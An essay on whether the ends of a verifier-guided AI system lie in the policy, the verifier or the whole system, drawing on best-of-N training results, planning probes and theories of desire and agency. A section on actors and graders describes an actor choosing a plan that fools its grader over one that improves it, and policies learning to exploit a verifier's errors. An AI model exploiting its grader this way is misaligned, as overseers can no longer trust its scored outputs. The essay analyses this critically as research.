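| 1 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 98.3% |

In the table, after three rounds, the policy nearly always does something it almost never did at first, and it no longer needs the checker. Real training would fall short of this, but the table shows why arguments based on the policy's initial range are weak once training begins.

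Repeated distillation also compounds the verifier's errors. In the earlier example, where the verifier's top-scoring 5 per cent of answers are worthless, average quality peaked at 0.62 with best-of-4. A second round of best-of-4 distillation would be equivalent to best-of-16 and lower quality to 0.39. The policy would then be writing the worthless answers itself, so removing the verifier would no longer prevent them.

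### A policy trained to work with a verifier

Instead of replacing the search, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained policies to do well as part of it. In the reinforcement learning version, each round of training has three steps:

1. Best-of-N sampling selects an answer.
2. The true reward, such as whether the answer is correct, grades it.
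3. Training makes that answer more likely if its reward was above the average for best-of-N, and less likely if it was below.

Because the true reward scores the answer the verifier picks, the policy can learn to compensate for the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier overrates tidy wrong answers, the policy loses reward whenever it writes one and the verifier picks it, so training discourages such answers. The policy could then follow the true objective more closely than the verifier does, which is a reason to locate the end in the policy.

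When an exact checker picks the answer, this training concentrates on hard problems. With 32 answers per problem, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 3 to 4 per cent raises the search's success rate from 62 to 73 per cent. Raising the single-attempt rate from 50 to 51 per cent makes no noticeable difference, because the search already succeeds almost every time.

Chow and colleagues tested the approach on Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters:

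| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, verifier picks from 32 answers | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, at least one of 32 correct | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval (programming), at least one of 16 correct | 61.6% | 67.1% |

The policy improved on all three, but the verifier still failed to pick a correct answer on more than half of the MATH problems where one was available. Chow and colleagues report that the trained models mix their best answers with more varied ones.

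When a policy has been trained to work with a checker, it is harder to tell what the policy is aiming at when it works alone. Suppose one method solves 60 per cent of problems, another solves the remaining 40 per cent, and the policy can't tell which method a problem needs. If it gets only one attempt, it should always use the first method and solve 60 per cent. With 16 attempts and an exact checker, it should use each method about half the time, which solves nearly everything. Without the checker, this second policy gets only 50 per cent. The lower figure wouldn't show that the policy had stopped aiming at correct answers, because it learned to produce attempts for a checker to select from.

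### After the verifier is gone

Suppose developers train a policy with the brevity verifier until it answers the price question with "£50." by itself, and then delete the verifier. The verifier originally set the end. This one answer doesn't show whether the policy now has that end, because the policy might have memorised the answer.

One could first check whether the policy also gives short answers to questions on other subjects. Then one could add an obstacle, such as requiring a full sentence. The original search would have switched to "It ends at £48.", the shortest sentence available, and a policy with brevity as its end should do something similar. A harder test is to explain a new abbreviation in the prompt. A policy that aims at short answers has a reason to start using it, while one with a habit of writing familiar short phrases doesn't. A policy that passed only the first test would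 have habits without having the end itself. The verifier's end would explain how the policy acquired those habits, as natural selection explains a moth's attraction to light.

The verifier's ranking could also survive in a less obvious form. If training reaches the regularized optimum described earlier, the difference between two answers' scores is

$$s(y_1)-s(y_2) \;=\; \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)}\right].$$

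In the earlier two-answer example at β = 1, answer B went from 10 to 23.2 per cent and answer A from 90 to 76.8 per cent. Putting these into the formula gives a difference of 1, which is what the verifier assigned. The calculation needs both the old and the new policy, because the new one alone doesn't show which preferences came from the verifier and which it already had.

In practice, the recovered scores can be poor. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used this kind of comparison to choose each paragraph of a solution from four candidates. Across three models, this solved 63.5 per cent of a set of MATH problems, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random. This may be because training stops well short of the optimum, or because a comparison that works for whole answers does not work for single paragraphs.

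### One network in both roles

When the same network is both policy and verifier, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, you can't delete the verifier and keep the policy. Chen and colleagues studied how the two jobs are related by training three Qwen2.5 models on each job separately. In one version, the model earned reward for solving mathematics problems. In the other, it wrote solutions, a program checked their final answers, and the model earned reward only for correctly judging which solutions were right. The team used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and left out problems that the model never solved.

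The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy at judging solutions that a different model had written.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
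| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge, with no reward for solving problems, solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the benefit runs in one direction, since training to solve did little for judging. The results for the two smaller models clearly support this, but in the largest, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge.

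The two versions solve problems equally well, although one was rewarded for solving and the other for judging. This suggests that a network's end isn't simply whatever its training rewarded. A better explanation is that both kinds of training improve the same knowledge of what makes a solution right, and the prompt determines whether the network uses that knowledge to write or to judge. Such knowledge is closer to a belief than to an end, which was also the difficulty with a verifier that outputs a probability. A model can also write an answer and then judge it to be wrong, so using the same network for both tasks doesn't guarantee that the results agree.

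### Plans inside a policy

A policy could have means and ends of its own if it plans internally before it acts. The clearest evidence of such planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent with no separate world model or built-in search. Its network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Agents of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero.

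The team first trained simple classifiers to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board, and across the whole grid, the predictions from the network's activity formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

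The paths also changed as the agent computed. In one puzzle, it replaced an attractive but impossible route with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. It extended several paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When Bush and colleagues altered the activity that represented the plan, the agent formed and carried out the plan they had chosen.

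Working backwards from a target is what one would expect of a system that treats the target as an end and the pushes as means. Nothing outside the network scores the plans while it plays, so here the means-end structure is inside the policy. The experiments can't show whether the end is getting boxes onto targets or the reward that came with it in training. Gwern and Turner disagreed over the same ambiguity in AlphaZero.

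Language models show less planning of this kind, at least the small ones that researchers have examined most closely. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it both to write a particular word later and to write text that leads up to that word. Predicting the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since one could do that with a model that always writes the same word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that suppressing the representation change what the model later writes.

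Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant". Here "an" is a means to "accountant", though on a very small scale. Of the five models they analysed internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was right. Features representing "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely.

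Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer stretch. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme stored at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with their normal rhyming success rate of about 60 per cent. But the models were as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording of the second line as from the altered wording, so the rest of the line did little to prepare for it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had earlier found such preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which wrote a line that led up to its last word, "rabbit".

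Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models, so these results probably understate what the largest current models do. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared three model families and found that information about planned text became stronger with scale in all of them, but its strength and location also varied a lot between architectures.

### Estimates of success inside a policy

A policy may also contain something like a verifier. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model would answer correctly. The network needed less than 1 per cent of the values in a layer, and they called these value neurons. They then set the top 1 per cent to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over four choices of layer, accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, compared with 74.6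 per cent when they zeroed the same number at random. They also tested factual recall in one layer, and it changed by less than four points.

A second signal tracks how much each new paragraph changes the chance of success. Using it to choose among four candidate paragraphs raised accuracy from 66.1 per cent with random choice to 72.3 per cent. So the policy already contains some of the information that a process reward model supplies.

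The team calls its causal evidence preliminary. The neurons it selected may overlap with unusually active ones, and removing those could damage reasoning for unrelated reasons. Even a real internal estimate of success would only be a forecast. It would be evidence of an end if the policy itself acted on it, for example by abandoning an approach when the estimate dropped. In the search experiment, an outside program read the signal and made the choice.

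### Can a policy that imitates text have ends?

Most language-model policies first learn to predict human text. One might object that such a policy has dispositions but no ends, because it writes like whoever wrote the text so far, whether a chess player or a poet. The LessWrong post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* contrasts agents, which take steps they don't value in themselves in order to reach a goal, with text simulators, for which "the action is the goal". A simulator has no incentive, for instance, to steer a text towards something easier to predict.

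The choice of "an" before "accountant" is at best a weak counterexample, because "an" is also the best prediction of the next word. Better evidence would be a step that is worse as imitation but useful later. Imitation training does little to encourage such steps. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, the training text supplies the right next word even after the model has predicted a wrong one, so a failure to plan has few consequences. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes. The objection is therefore weaker for a policy that has trained on the results of its own attempts than for one trained only by imitation.

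Dispositionalists would also reject the contrast between dispositions and ends, since they think having a desire is just having the right set of dispositions. The question is then whether a policy's dispositions are stable enough. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that they are not. Language agents, they say, inherit hallucinations and unpredictability from the underlying models and can be talked out of their instructions, so people should not assume that they sustain coherent goals. Adding memory and tools doesn't solve this. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead require that an agent's history, environment and capacity to adapt always influence its goals. A frozen policy that answers each question afresh has almost no history to draw on.

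These criticisms are hard to answer if the claim is that a pretrained policy has one end that it brings to every task. More plausibly, the policy can pursue many ends and the prompt selects one, as the character descriptions did in Smallville. Training on the results of search could then make one of these ends the default. One could test how firmly it is set by taking a policy trained with the correctness verifier, removing the verifier, and having the teacher from the earlier example ask for a convincing wrong option for a multiple-choice test. If the policy readily supplies one, it is using what it knows about correctness for the teacher's purpose. If it keeps giving the right price whatever the teacher asks for, it could have an end of its own or just a habit, and the tests with obstacles and new means would be needed to tell which.

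## Are the ends in the system as a whole?

A selection rule uses the verifier's scores to choose an answer, but it can choose only among answers that the policy has written. We therefore need both the policy and the verifier to explain why the system returned one answer and not another, because the policy made that answer available and the verifier's scores led the rule to choose it over the rest. Byrnes likewise calls only the combination of the planner and its training a reward maximizer.

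The case is clearest when the system's most likely answer is neither the policy's most probable answer nor the verifier's highest-scoring one. Suppose a system samples from the regularized optimum described earlier, with β = 1, so the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the policy times the exponential of the verifier's score.

| | Policy's probability | Verifier's score | Share of returned answers |
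|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| Answer B | 35% | 1 | 50% |
| Answer C | 5% | 2 | 19% |

The policy ranks A first and the verifier ranks C first, but the system returns B most often and C least often, so its ranking matches neither model's.

This still falls short of having an end. Wind and current can together carry a drifting boat somewhere that neither would take it alone, without the boat having a destination. The argument that the whole system has ends also requires an account of what makes something an agent with goals.

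### Acting for the sake of later steps

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that agency comes in several forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for the most basic one, minimal agency. He adds that systems that search forward using a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

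One set of conditions for minimal agency comes from Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022):

- A process that includes learning has shaped how the system responds to different inputs.
- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. It uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction with an environment.

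Butlin contrasts AlexNet, which learned to label pictures, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet fails the second condition. In an Atari game, each move affects the screens that follow. DQN's learning rule passes credit for a reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible, so DQN can learn to give up points now for more points later.

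Butlin also holds that parts have functions while whole systems have goals, because the whole system produces the sequence of outputs that leads to the feedback. A heart, for example, can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent. On this view, the verifier's function is to score and the policy's function is to write, and any goal would belong to the system that combines them.

Forward search makes the link between an action and its consequences more explicit. Butlin's example is R-Max, which keeps tables of what follows each action and how much reward each state brings. It evaluates every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and takes the first action of the best sequence. This looks more like acting for a reason than DQN's play does, because R-Max picks its first action based on a state it predicts several steps later. Correcting a table would change R-Max's choice immediately, whereas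 DQN would usually need to play more games before its estimates adjusted.

### When only the text responds

In a pure reasoning search, an early step changes only the text that later steps continue. Butlin (2022) discusses several similar cases and finds that none is enough for agency. A translation system that uses beam search outputs whole sentences and doesn't select them for their effects on later inputs. In a bandit problem, a system learns which of several options gives the most reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. Planning with a model that a programmer supplied involves no learning. Best-of-N sampling looks much like the translation system, since it compares complete answers and returns one.

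A system that searches over steps has a better claim to having ends. Butlin argues that pretrained language models are not agents, because their outputs didn't affect their inputs during training. He adds that producing one output for the sake of later ones requires a way to evaluate sequences. A verifier trained on whether continuations succeed partly meets both requirements. Its labels record how well the policy continued from each prefix, and the search uses its scores to keep the steps that are likely to lead to success.

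It is less clear whether text that only the system writes can count as an environment. If an environment has to be able to respond, a search for a proof in ordinary language fails the second condition, while a search that gets error messages from Lean after each step could pass. Web agents are an easier case. Butlin says a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted how a user would reply to each possible message, evaluated the resulting conversation, and used both to choose what to write. WebDreamer does much the same with webpages.

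Because the conditions concern a system's history, two systems that behave identically can differ in agency. Suppose developers use supervised learning to train a new policy until it gives the same answers that a search selects. Butlin says that a system trained to mimic an agent in this way isn't an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to what one output makes possible later.

### Theories of desire

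According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is action-based. In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Only the complete system returns answers, so on this version the desire belongs to the whole system. But this version also implies that someone with a stutter desires to stutter. On a stricter version, the dispositionalism described earlier, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. This disposition also requires the whole system, because the policy supplies the possible actions, the verifier's estimate serves as the belief, and the selection rule uses the estimate to make a choice.

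On a third version, desires are mental states whose function is to produce action. A desire could then be located in one part of the system. The verifier's score is a reasonable candidate, since developers add it to determine what the system returns.

Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory gives a different result. It holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A frozen policy and verifier no longer learn, so on this theory the system has no desires when it answers questions. During training, the desires belong to the system together with its training process. If the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, that larger system desires right answers. If developers reward the policy with the verifier's score instead, it desires whatever the score represents.

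In the abstract of "Desire in AI" on PhilPeople, Butlin notes that forms of learning similar to those in AI are associated with human and animal desires, and suggests that cases from AI can help to evaluate proposed conditions for desire. Freezing a system is one such case. On Schroeder's theory, the system stops wanting right answers the moment it is frozen. But it behaves the same just before and just after the freeze, so anyone who thinks it wanted right answers before will find it hard to deny that it wants them after.

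The philosophers Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good, which is different from believing that it is good. A high score from the verifier is the closest thing in the system to such an appearance. If a number can count as an appearance, their theory supports locating the system's ends in the verifier.

On interpretive and dispositional theories, having desires depends on patterns of behaviour, and here the behaviour is the whole system's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a restriction, which the slides from Sorbonne Université call the Reality Requirement. Something has no mental states if a distinct being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails this requirement because of its puppeteer, as does Microsoft because of its employees. A verifier-guided search passes as long as neither model has beliefs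 and desires about what the system returns. If a very capable policy did have them, and they explained all the system's answers, the system as a whole would fail the requirement and so have no desires.

### One agent or two?

In the online discussion of Turner's argument about actors and graders, two participants disagreed about whether such a design works against itself. One described it as two agents. The person who builds or acts as the grader tries to avoid errors in the ratings, while the actor looks for the highest-rated plan, even if that rating is an error. This participant compared the actor to a program that inspects another program's code for ways to crash it, and said designers should expect this to happen.

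The other participant replied that a whole can try to do something that most of its members don't. A big company tries to make money even if most of its employees have other aims. Similarly, the person and the actor could together be trying to avoid grading errors, if the grader gives high ratings to plans for making it more reliable.

The first participant pointed out that the actor will choose a plan for improving the grader only if that plan scores higher than every plan that would fool the grader. If the best plan for improving the grader gets 0.90 and a misleading plan gets 0.95, the actor picks the misleading one. The other participant agreed but thought an AI given its values directly would have the same conflict with its designers.

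The first participant had also claimed that the actor works against its own interests, but withdrew the claim for an actor whose only standard is the rating. For such an actor, a plan that fools the grader isn't a mistake.

Ordinary best-of-N has no conflict of this kind, because the policy is frozen and the verifier's scores don't change what it writes. Training can create one, since a policy trained against a fixed verifier learns to write answers that the verifier overrates. DeepSeekMath-V2 is more like the company. Its verifier could have earned full reward while inventing flaws, but the meta-verifier caught these, so the training process as a whole corrected an error that the verifier's own reward didn't penalize.

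### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing in advance which part is the agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

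The main example is a mouse that chooses between a square on the left and one on the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left.

We can find out what the mouse values for its own sake by removing an outcome's later effects and checking whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so its position is a means. The mouse adapts to the location of the cheese even though nothing else in the example depends on getting it, so the cheese is an end.

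Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps behaving as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes when considered together with the process that created it. They reach the same result for reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally doesn't. Butlin disagrees about frozen systems because he looks at how a system came to behave as it does rather than how it would respond to a change now.

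Suppose the shop in the price example starts accepting prices only in pence, but the system's input doesn't mention the change. If the verifier is frozen, the system keeps returning "£48" and fails the test. If developers retrain the verifier with only answers in pence marked as right, the search starts returning those answers whenever the policy generates one. A frozen system might also adapt if the question mentioned the new rule, because the question is part of the verifier's input.

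The result depends on what counts as part of the system:

| Inside the system | What changes | Does its behaviour adapt? | Apparent end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The verifier | No | None |
| Policy and selection rule | The verifier | Yes | A high score |
| Policy, rule and frozen verifier | The shop's rule | Only if the question mentions it | Unclear |
| All of these and the training | The shop's rule and the labels | Yes, after retraining | An answer the labels count as right |

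The second row treats the verifier as part of the surroundings, so replacing it changes what the system's choices lead to. The search would follow the new scores even if nothing else depended on them, which makes a high score an end by this test. The third row treats the verifier as part of the system, so replacing it is more like altering the system itself than changing its surroundings.

Reinforcement learning theory has no rule for choosing which row to use. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They list the boundary between the two among the questions that a standard model of an agent could help answer.

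### How well does a goal predict the choices?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use prediction instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. For a single choice among k options and a possible goal U, their measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_\rho(a)\big] + \log k, \qquad \pi_\rho(a) \propto e^{\rho\,U(a)}.$$

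Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and π_ρ is the expected behaviour of an agent that pursues U with skill ρ. When ρ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when ρ is large it almost always picks the best option. The measure takes the value of ρ that best predicts the system's actual choices and compares that prediction with random guessing. For a mouse choosing between two directions, always going towards the cheese gives 0.69 nats, and going towards it 80 per cent of the time gives 0.19.

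In the price example, there are four possible answers, so the highest possible figure is log 4, or 1.39. The measure gives the following results for the policy alone and for best-of-16 with the correctness verifier:

| Possible goal | Policy alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| A high verifier score | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| A long answer | 0.02 | 1.38 |

The policy alone answers correctly half the time, which is no better than choosing among the four at random. The verifier alone returns nothing. Almost all the measured goal-directedness appears only when the two are combined, which supports the view that the end belongs to the system as a whole.

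The table is less useful for identifying the end. Length predicts the answers as well as the score does, because answer D happens to be both the longest and the highest-scoring. The goal of a right answer gets a lower figure because it doesn't predict whether the system will return B or D. The measure also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. With the brevity verifier, the system gets 0.67 for "a right answer" although it nearly always returns a wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

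They also warn against measuring goal-directedness towards a system's own outputs, because any deterministic policy would then count as maximally goal-directed towards some goal. This is a particular problem for a reasoning search, because correctness, length and score are all properties of the text the system returns.

The measure can't separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a goal only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the goal itself. If the goal is, say, that a customer pays the right price, the returned text is such a variable. So the measure can help show that a system is pursuing something, but identifying which of its goals is the end requires a test like the one Kenton and colleagues use.

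### Can one replaced part change the whole's ends?

Replacing the correctness verifier with the brevity verifier turns a system that returns correct answers into one that returns short answers. If replacing one part changes the system's end, one might say that the end never belonged to the system as a whole. A comment on the LessWrong post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raises a similar doubt. If a system can work out which action would produce the most X, and can do the same for Y when asked, it is unclear whether it wants either.

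This objection doesn't succeed just because the system's ends depend on one part. Damage to one region of the brain can change what a person wants, but that doesn't mean the earlier wants belonged to that region and not to the person.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, treats some changes of this kind as evidence that the ends belong to the whole. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's goals change when members join or leave, because the goals come from what the members want. The talk takes this as a sign that the club is more deeply integrated than the company. It also argues that genuine caring requires parts that themselves care, whereas the Reality Requirement disqualifies Microsoft because its employees have desires of their own.

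A system that searches many candidates resembles a company. In the price example, developers could replace the policy with any other that sometimes writes D, and with enough candidates the system would still usually return D. Only replacing the verifier changes what the system aims at, much as a new owner might change a company's purpose. The system in this section's first table is more like a club. If a new policy gave all three answers equal probability, the system's most likely answer would change from B to C, which would have a 67 per cent share. A new verifier could also change the most likely answer. The objection is therefore stronger against a system that searches many candidates than against one that stays close to its policy.

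However, the club's goals come from members who want things, and it is doubtful that a policy's probabilities are wants. If they are only habits, the system is like the boat. The talk suggests that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from the makers of AlphaZero, doesn't really care about winning, and that the same may be true of language models.

### Is there any further fact?

Dennett's view suggests that there may be no fact about where the ends are beyond which description predicts best. "The verifier aims at right answers" and "the system aims at right answers" would then be two summaries of the same machinery, and we could use whichever predicts better.

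Some apparent disagreements do disappear in this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences, which can differ in form but mean the same thing. They argue that the numbers in a reward function have meaning only through the preferences they express. Doubling all the verifier's scores doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, so it would be pointless to ask whether the system pursues the original score or the doubled one.

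Length and score predict the same answer to the price question, but if D is unavailable, the system returns B, whereas a search for length would return C. Someone who holds that only prediction matters can accept this by requiring a description to also predict what would happen after such changes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's responses to interventions may help distinguish its true goals from ones that fit by coincidence, and that examining a network's internal workings could also help.

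The best description would still depend on what one wants to predict. Treating the system as a single agent that seeks right answers is convenient for predicting its next answer. Predicting the effect of a new verifier requires a description of the parts, and predicting the effect of new labels requires one that includes training. On the view that only prediction matters, each description is correct for its purpose, and there is no further question about which one is right.

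*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the opposite position. It defines agency as a genuine kind whose essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. If that is right, whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on which description is convenient. There is a good case for calling WebDreamer an agent, because it predicts the pages that several actions would lead to and takes only one of those actions. The agent would be the combined system, since neither the proposals nor the ratings would be enough without the predictions. Best-of-N compares finished answers without modelling what would happen if it returned them, so it wouldn't count as an agent, even if a goal predicted its choices well.
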